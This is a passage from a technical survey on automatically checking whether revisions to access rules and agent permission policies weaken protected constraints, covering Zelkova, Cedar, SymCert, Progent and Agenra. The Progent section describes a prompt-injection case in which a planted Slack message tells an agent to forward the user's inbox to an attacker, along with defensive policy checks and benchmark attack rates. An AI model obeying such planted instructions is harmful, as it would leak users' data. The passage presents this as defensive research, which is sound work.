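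Comparing rules only by their consequences in a chosen vocabulary is harder than ordinary entailment. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2017) proved in *Conservative Extensions in Guarded and Two-Variable Fragments* that this comparison is undecidable in both the guarded fragment and the two-variable fragment, even though entailment is decidable in each. The comparison is 2EXPTIME-complete for rules that are both guarded and limited to two variables.

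The proof for guarded rules uses a simple computer with two counters. One set of statements describes how a run begins and requires each unfinished step to have a successor. A second set uses new terms to add that the run either never ends or contains an error. If the computer halts, a description of its complete, correct run is compatible with the first set but not with the second, so the second set adds a claim in the old vocabulary. A method for deciding whether the second set adds such a claim would therefore also decide whether the computer halts.

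The result also depends on the language used for the comparison. Suppose an archive's old rules require every record to have one keyholder on the staff and another who isn't, so every record has at least two keyholders. The new rules require only one. If the comparison uses just the words "record" and "keyholder", the lost requirement can be expressed in full first-order logic but not in guarded rules with two variables, which can't count keyholders. A test limited to those guarded rules would therefore find no lost consequences and pass the change, even though the archive would lose its two-person safeguard. Jung and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure.

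A checker can often avoid the problem by choosing a vocabulary that contains every term in the old rules, or by unfolding the old definitions into terms that both versions share. Either way, the comparison becomes ordinary entailment, which is decidable in both fragments.

### Access rights that change

Rules about access often include rules for changing access, such as "the keeper of a record may let a colleague read it". In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman represented a system with such rules as a table with a row for each user, a column for each user or file, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands can add or delete rights, and create or remove users and files, if certain rights are already present. The *safety question* is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacked it.

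A revision may add a command that grants nothing by itself but lets people pass on a right until an outsider has it. So if the protected constraint is that no outsider ever gains the right to read a sealed record, the checker has to consider everything the commands could lead to.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved the question undecidable by making the table simulate a computer. Each user stands for one square of the computer's memory, and the rights in the user's own cell encode the symbol in that square. Commands carry out the program's steps and create new users when it needs more memory. The critical right leaks exactly when the program halts, because a final command grants it at that point.

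Restricting the commands can make the question decidable:

- If no command creates users or files, the problem is PSPACE-complete. With 10 users, 10 files and two rights, the table has 200 cells and there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible tables, but a search only has to remember a few at a time.
- If each command makes only one change, the problem is NP-complete, because the shortest leak has a known maximum length.
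- In the *take-grant* model, where users can only take rights from one another, grant them, create new users or files, or give up rights, the question takes linear time.

Forbidding commands that delete rights is not enough, as Harrison and Ruzzo showed in 1978.

When rules are arbitrary programs, almost every comparison is undecidable. Rice's theorem covers any question about what a program computes, rather than how it is written, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. "Does this program refuse every contractor who asks for a sealed record?" is such a question. A program could admit the contractor only if some unrelated calculation finishes, so a checker would have to determine whether it does. A checker can still settle many individual cases, and all of them if the rule language has no unlimited loops and each request has a limited size.

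### Worst cases and ordinary ones

These results describe the worst inputs of each length. A coNP-complete comparison may take a fraction of a second for a real rule book, because SAT solvers exploit regularities that the hardest formulas lack. Likewise, "undecidable" means that no single method handles every pair of rule sets, but a particular pair can still be easy to compare. If a change only deletes an exemption from a first-order ban, for example, the proof that the ban is no weaker may take a few lines.

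The worst case matters more when the proposer wants to hide a weakening, because they can write rules that make the search as hard as possible, much as Sun and Robaldo's contradictory norms do.

Lower bounds also vary in how secure they are. Researchers have often argued that a problem needs exponential time by assuming the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a restricted form of the satisfiability problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow 2026) reports that an OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof that the proof checker Lean verified, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Lower bounds based on the hypothesis have therefore lost that support.

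The completeness results above rest on translations between problems, so they hold whether or not P equals NP. That question remains open, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the coNP-complete comparisons is still possible in principle. Problems that are complete for EXPTIME or 2EXPTIME, such as comparing CTL rules, provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P equals NP.

A method can still be slow even if its running time grows more slowly than any exponential. For example, a running time of 2 to the power of *n*/log₂ *n* does so, but it means about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 1,000 variables.

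### When the answer is "unknown"

A checker can fail to reach a verdict because the question is undecidable or because the checker runs out of time or memory. If it approved the revision by default, a proposer could get any weakening through by making it complicated enough. It is safer to reject the revision, search for counterexamples up to a stated limit, or require a proof from the proposer.

Rejection keeps the old rules in force, and the proposer can try again with simpler ones. She might replace "exactly 24 hours later" with a range, or split one large revision into steps that the checker can handle. Some harmless revisions will still fail. Rejection can also be unsafe, because the old rules may contain an urgent fault. In that case, an authority could allow a temporary change that only adds prohibitions, if its rules have no priorities or exceptions and its constraint doesn't guarantee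 that something stays possible.

A limited search might cover every history of up to 30 days, or every situation with up to five people. It often finds real weakenings, but finding none proves little by itself, because a 30-day search would miss an exemption that begins on day 31. Finding none is conclusive only if a theorem guarantees that any counterexample fits within the limit, as with pure bans on three individuals. The checker should therefore report the limit with the result, and treat the result as "unknown" if it finds no weakening and no such theorem applies.

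Requiring a proof shifts the hard work to the proposer. Finding one may take years, but a program can check each step, even in full first-order logic. The calculi of Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas supply such proofs for conditional norms, and a counterexample whenever no proof exists. In the worst cases, however, a proof may be too long to write down. For timed rules and arbitrary programs, any reliable proof system also leaves some harmless revisions without a proof. The archive would have to reject those revisions or have its trustees accept the risk openly, with a record that the checker never passed them.

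## Working checkers for access rules

Checkers for access rules rarely return "unknown". *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano et al., 2018) describes Zelkova, a program that compares access policies for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A *policy* is a set of rules that determines which requests AWS grants. At the time, Zelkova received between a few million and tens of millions of questions a day, and it answered 99% of a random sample of one million within 160 milliseconds. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) cites a 2022 figure of a billion questions a day.

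Access rules suit automatic comparison because each decision, and so each counterexample, involves only a single request.

### Policies as formulas

An AWS policy is a list of statements. Each statement allows or denies certain *principals* (people, groups or programs) certain actions on certain resources, sometimes under conditions. A request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and none denies it, so the order of the statements doesn't matter. Zelkova turns the policy into a formula that is true of exactly the requests that succeed.

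Backes and colleagues illustrate this with two policies for the files of a university course:

- **Policy X:** Students may fetch the exam. Teaching assistants may fetch the exam and the answers.
- **Policy Y:** Anyone may fetch any file in the course folder, except that students may not fetch the answers.

Let *p* be the principal and *r* the file. All the statements are about fetching, so we can leave the action out:

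- **X:** (*p* = student ∧ *r* = exam) ∨ (*p* = assistant ∧ (*r* = exam ∨ *r* = answers))
- **Y:** *r* is in the course folder ∧ ¬(*p* = student ∧ *r* = answers)

Zelkova passes such formulas to an *SMT solver*, which extends a SAT solver with reasoning about text, numbers and other kinds of data. It first checks whether any request satisfies "X and not Y". None does, because X covers only two files, both in the folder, and never gives students the answers. It then checks "Y and not X" and finds that many requests satisfy it. Under Y, a student could fetch the class roster, and a stranger could fetch the answers. Replacing X with Y would therefore make the course's files public, even though only Y contains a denial.

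The first result relies on each request having exactly one principal. If a teaching assistant could also count as a student, X would let her fetch the answers and Y would not, so the two policies would be incomparable.

Running the test in both directions gives one of four verdicts: less permissive, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable. Zelkova returns "unknown" if a policy uses a construct it can't handle or if the solvers run out of time. In 2018 it returned only the verdict, and Backes and colleagues left showing the user a concrete request for future work. AWS now also offers customers a one-way test, CheckNoNewAccess, which compares an edited policy with the existing one and fails the edit if it might allow anything new.

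Most of the difficulty comes from wildcards in names, which make the problem PSPACE-complete. In a pattern, ∗ stands for any run of characters. Every string that matches ab∗b∗b∗b also matches a∗b∗b∗b, because the first ∗ of the second pattern can match the extra *b*. Both of the general-purpose solvers that Zelkova used failed to determine this. AWS therefore built a third solver, which converts patterns into finite automata, and Zelkova runs all three at once and takes the first answer. Among a million checks for which a solution existed, the third solver was fastest only 525 times, but in many of those cases the other two would never have finished.

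Missing information can also make a policy looser than it looks. In another example, two policies let anyone send messages to a queue if the message comes from a particular source. The second policy adds the prefix "ForAllValues" to the condition, which makes it true for any request that names no source. Anyone can then send messages to the queue by leaving the source out. Searching for risky wildcards, as some AWS customers used to do, can't distinguish the two policies because both contain the same wildcard for "anyone". Zelkova reports that only the second is open to the world.

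### Testing against a boundary

A Zelkova user can test a protected constraint alone by writing it as a separate policy that allows everything the constraint doesn't forbid.

Suppose the university wants people to fetch files only from its private network. The boundary policy has two statements:

- Anyone may fetch files from inside the network.
- Anyone may perform any other action from anywhere.

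A course policy respects the constraint if it allows nothing beyond this boundary. The second statement makes the test ignore uploads and other actions that the constraint doesn't concern. It could be reckless in a policy in use, but nobody puts the boundary policy into force. The archive's boundary would allow the 18 requests that its ban on disclosing sealed records doesn't forbid.

A boundary can also set the minimum access that a policy must allow. The solver then searches for a request that the boundary allows and the real policy refuses. AWS runs this kind of test when a customer signs up for its threat-detection service, to check that the customer's policy gives the service the access it needs. An archive could use the same kind of test to protect patients' permission to read their own files. A comparison of prohibitions would miss the loss of that permission.

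### Cedar and its four verdicts

Torlak describes Zelkova's translation into formulas as sound but not complete. A checker is *sound* if, whenever it reports no new access, there is none. It is *complete* if every report of new access corresponds to a request that could occur, so an incomplete checker can raise false alarms.

Cedar's designers limited what people can write in the language so that comparisons would be sound, complete and decidable. Cedar rules have no general loops or side effects, and they can multiply a number by a constant but not by another variable. As in AWS policies, Cedar refuses a request unless a *permit* rule covers it, and a single *forbid* rule overrides all permits.

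AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents an open-source tool that compares two sets of Cedar rules and returns the same four verdicts as Zelkova. "More permissive" means the prohibitions have weakened, and "less permissive" means they have strengthened.

The tool compares the two rule sets separately for each combination of user type, action and resource type. If one set is more permissive for viewing but less permissive for commenting, the two sets are incomparable overall.

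In AWS's example, a photo-sharing app has one long rule that lets owners view and comment on their photos, and lets anyone view and comment on image files that aren't private. A developer splits it into three shorter rules: one permits owners, one permits everyone for image files, and one forbids access to private files. The tool reports that the new rules are less permissive for both actions, because the forbid rule blocks owners from their own private photos. Moving the privacy condition into the second rule, as an "unless" clause, makes the two versions equivalent.

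A checker that detects only weakened prohibitions would pass the first rewrite. It would also pass a rule set that denies every request, much as contradictory duties seem to preserve every constraint. The Cedar tool therefore also warns about rule sets that deny every request for some action and about permits that can never take effect.

### What the schema and the hierarchy contribute

A Cedar *schema* lists the kinds of things in an application, their attributes, and which actions apply to which kinds. The main example in *Cedar* is TinyTodo, an app for shared to-do lists. In its schema, only users can create lists, and every list has an owner and a group of readers. The comparison can then skip requests that can't occur, such as a team trying to create a list. The schema also determines the type of every expression in a rule, which is required to translate the rule into formulas. Because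 the schema supplies some of the background facts for the comparison, an error in the schema can make the result wrong.

The *entity hierarchy* records which users belong to which teams and which teams belong to larger teams, and a rule about a team covers everyone below it. TinyTodo's original rules let any user create lists and see which lists she owns, but forbid interns to create lists. An editor merges these into one rule with an exception for interns. The solver finds that the new rules allow less, and returns a counterexample in which Aaron, an intern, asks to see his own lists. The exception covers both actions, but the old ban covered only creating lists. Limiting the exception to that action restores the original meaning.

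Membership can also cause false alarms. Suppose a rule applies only if team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. Cedar doesn't allow such cycles, so the rule never applies, but a solver without that information would construct a cycle and report a request that can't occur. Ruling out cycles among all possible teams would require a "for every team" statement, which would make the comparison undecidable. But a rule can examine only finitely many things, namely those it mentions and those it reaches from the request, such as the readers of the requested list. Cedar's compiler therefore rules out cycles among these alone, which is enough to prevent the false alarms.

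The verdict then covers every hierarchy that fits the schema, so nobody has to repeat the comparison when an intern changes teams.

### Proofs about the checker

SymCert gives users a reason to trust a pass, by proving in the proof assistant Lean that Cedar's comparison software is correct. Torlak verified four components:

- a compiler that translates rules into formulas;
- an authorizer that combines permits and forbids into one decision;
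- an enforcer that adds the conditions on the hierarchy;
- an extractor that turns the solver's answer into a concrete request and data.

The extractor is hard to build because a solver's answer describes infinitely many possible entities and may contain cycles among those that the rules never examine. In one example, a rule lets everyone take introductory computer science courses, and the solver's answer includes a course category that belongs to itself. The extractor keeps the memberships of everything the rules examine, removes all other memberships, and then discards whatever the rules, the request and the remaining data don't mention. This leaves a small scenario in which Alice asks to take a course called "Lean 101". Without this step, nobody could prove the checker complete, since a solver's answer might not correspond to any possible situation.

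Verifying about 1,700 lines of code took about 21,700 lines of proof and 505 hours. The proofs exposed subtle bugs in how the compiler simplified formulas and handled errors. Once the components were in place, modelling and verifying five kinds of analysis took one working day. These analyses test whether a rule set denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether two rule sets are equivalent, whether they are disjoint, and whether one allows everything the other does. The proofs also have to be updated when the language changes. When Cedar gained dates and durations, a developer new to Lean extended SymCert in eight days.

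Several parts are still trusted without proof. The proofs assume that the SMT solver is correct, so if it wrongly reported "no solution", the checker could accept a bad revision. AWS also runs a version written in Rust in production. It compares this version with the Lean original every day on random inputs, but these tests don't prove that the two versions always agree.

The checker's proofs also depend on the data containing every entity that the rules refer to. Cedar skips any rule that runs into an error, so a forbid rule that needs a missing entity blocks nothing. Incomplete data could therefore let through a request that the checker had proved would always be blocked.

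Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published. For each application, the median time was under 20 milliseconds to generate a question and under 40 milliseconds to solve it. The largest example has 15 rules, and the tool answered all 448 questions about it in seven seconds. The Cedar paper reported in 2024 an average of 75.1 milliseconds to generate and solve a question. The tool found two problems in each of three applications, where rules were redundant or another rule already covered everything they allowed. All the examples are small, so the timings don't show how the method performs with thousands of rules.

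### Agents whose permissions change during a task

An AI agent that sends email or moves files needs different permissions for different tasks, and may discover partway through a task that it needs more. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the agent's policy and revise it as the work proceeds. Each rule in the policy allows or forbids calls to one tool, such as "send email", depending on the details of the call. The system refuses any call that no rule covers.

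The danger is that the model revising the policy also reads untrusted material. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. Alice wants a summary of recent messages posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs new permissions. But one of the messages it then reads contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker.

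Progent therefore has an SMT solver classify each proposed revision. For every tool, the solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the current one refuses. If it finds none, the revision is a *narrowing* and takes effect at once. Otherwise, it is an *expansion* and needs approval. Adding the Slack tool is an expansion, while limiting Slack messages to Alice's own account is a narrowing. Permission to email the attacker would also be an expansion, even if the planted instruction had completely fooled the model.

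An incomparable revision, such as one that removes email but adds bank transfers, counts as an expansion under this test. The paper's overview instead defines an expansion as a strictly larger set of allowed calls, which would let incomparable revisions take effect without approval. The formal definition and the algorithm use the safer test.

Each change is compared with the current policy, so the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals, and restoring a removed permission requires a new approval. For lasting constraints, Progent has a separate layer of fixed rules that the system applies first. Shi and colleagues state that the combined policy never allows more than the fixed layer does. But under their algorithm, calls that no fixed rule covers pass to the model's policy, which may allow them. The fixed layer guarantees only its explicit bans, so a protected constraint belongs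 there as a "forbid" rule.

In the May 2026 version, Progent cut the success rate of planted instructions from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. But in these runs the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's classification therefore had no effect on the results, which measure how well the model writes policies. On AgentDojo, the policy the model wrote before the agent started work lowered the rate to 2.5% even without revisions.

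In other runs, fewer attacks succeeded when every expansion was refused than when every one was approved, and no attacks succeeded when people reviewed the first policy and each expansion. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so reviewers had few to read. The test can't stop attacks that stay within the agent's permissions, such as a product page that tricks the agent into choosing the attacker's product from several valid options.

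### Permissions that run out

Comparing single requests can give the wrong answer when permissions have a limited number of uses. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an agent with two permissions. The first allows one deletion of file B, and the second allows one deletion of file A. For each request, the system searches the permissions in order and deducts a use from the first one that fits and still has uses left. An editor then widens the first permission to cover either file.

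| Deletions, in order | Original permissions | After the widening |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | Allowed | Allowed |
| A, then B | Allowed | The second deletion fails |
| A, then A | The second deletion fails | Allowed |

At the start, both versions allow the agent to delete either A or B, so they are equivalent when compared on single requests. Over whole sequences they are incomparable, meaning that each allows a sequence the other forbids. If the agent deletes A first, the widened version counts that deletion against the first permission, so the agent can then delete A again but cannot delete B.

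Adding the usage counters to each request doesn't solve the problem, because the same history leaves the two versions with different counters. The checker has to pair each state of the old permissions with the state that the new ones reach after the same calls. Such a pairing is called a *simulation*, and it must meet three conditions:

1. The two starting states form a pair.
2. In every pair, the new permissions allow each call that the old ones allow.
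3. After any such call, the two resulting states also form a pair.

If the conditions hold, the new permissions allow every sequence of any length that the old ones allow. The widening fails after one step because, once the agent has deleted A, the old permissions still allow deleting B but the new ones don't.

Better bookkeeping can't remove the problem altogether. Suppose one permission allows the agent to delete A or B, another allows it to delete A or C, and each can be used only once. When the agent deletes A, the system has to use up one of the permissions without knowing whether the agent will try to delete B or C next, so either choice can turn out to be wrong.

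Agenra's test shows that old workflows still work, but not whether a ban has become weaker. For example, adding a second permission to delete A preserves every old workflow but also lets the agent delete A twice. Swapping the old and new permissions in the test's three conditions would give a test for weakening, because passing it would show that the new permissions allow no new sequence. Shivakumar and colleagues instead check safety separately, by searching a finite model for forbidden sequences up to a fixed length. In one application, searching sequences of up to six events took 0.8 seconds and visited about 67,000 states. Searching up to eight events took 154 seconds and visited 12.3 million.

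Checking a revision for lost workflows is much quicker, taking about a tenth of a second. On 51 revisions, Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that didn't. The researchers wrote these revisions themselves, so the perfect score may not carry over to real edits. They also certified one change from a real application, which doubled its free quota from five messages to ten. A revision can fail the test without being harmful, because the conditions are sufficient for preserving workflows but not necessary.

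The proofs assume that calls happen one at a time and share one record of use. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes what can go wrong when these assumptions don't hold. A user authorizes an agent to buy one item, and the agent delegates the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Neither exceeds its own limit, but together they can buy two items. Comparing each agent's policy with the user's would not reveal the problem.

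### From the policy to what people meant

These tools all compare one formal policy with another, so they can't detect a requirement that is missing from both. Agenra's own evaluation contains an example. The agent's task was to remove the private fields from a report and send the result to Alice, but the original policy required only that the message contain public text. In trials, agents proposed five messages whose text didn't come from the report, and the policy would have allowed all five. The researchers then added a rule about where the text must come from.

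Zhou and Zhang distinguish writing a policy that captures what the user permits from making sure that the running system enforces it. In their example, the user lets an agent send a certain summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues the agent a general credential for sending mail. The mail service accepts this credential and would deliver any message to anyone.

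They state the second task as another one-way comparison, in which every effect that the running system allows, described in the policy's terms, must be among those the policy allows. A program can check this if both sides use a decidable language and each tool's description includes everything the tool might do. But somebody has to write those descriptions and keep them up to date. If a tool starts forwarding its data to an outside company, its name and inputs may stay the same, in which case a checker like Progent's would not detect the change.

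New software can create a similar gap at the archive. Suppose its Cedar rules permit staff to perform any action on any record, but forbid the action "disclose" on sealed ones. An update then adds a "print" button to the software, and the schema lists "print" as a new action. Staff may now print sealed records and take them home. The rules themselves have not changed, so the checker returns "equivalent" when it compares the old and new versions.

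The tools also take the facts about people and files as given. In TinyTodo, the owner of a list can share it with all the interns by adding their team to the list's readers, without changing any rule. The photo app recognises images by their file names, so a text file renamed "notes.png" becomes visible to everyone unless its owner marks it private. As with the registrar's marks, comparing the rules does not detect such changes to the data.

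Duties such as "Staff must notify the patient within three days" are a different problem, because an access checker only decides whether to grant a request, and failing to notify a patient involves no request. The archive could turn part of this duty into a ban, such as "no one may disclose another record while a notice is overdue", and Cedar could then detect a revision that weakened the ban. But a clerk who discloses one record, never notifies the patient and never asks to disclose another would break the duty without violating the ban. To compare two versions of the duty itself, the archive needs the methods for traces.
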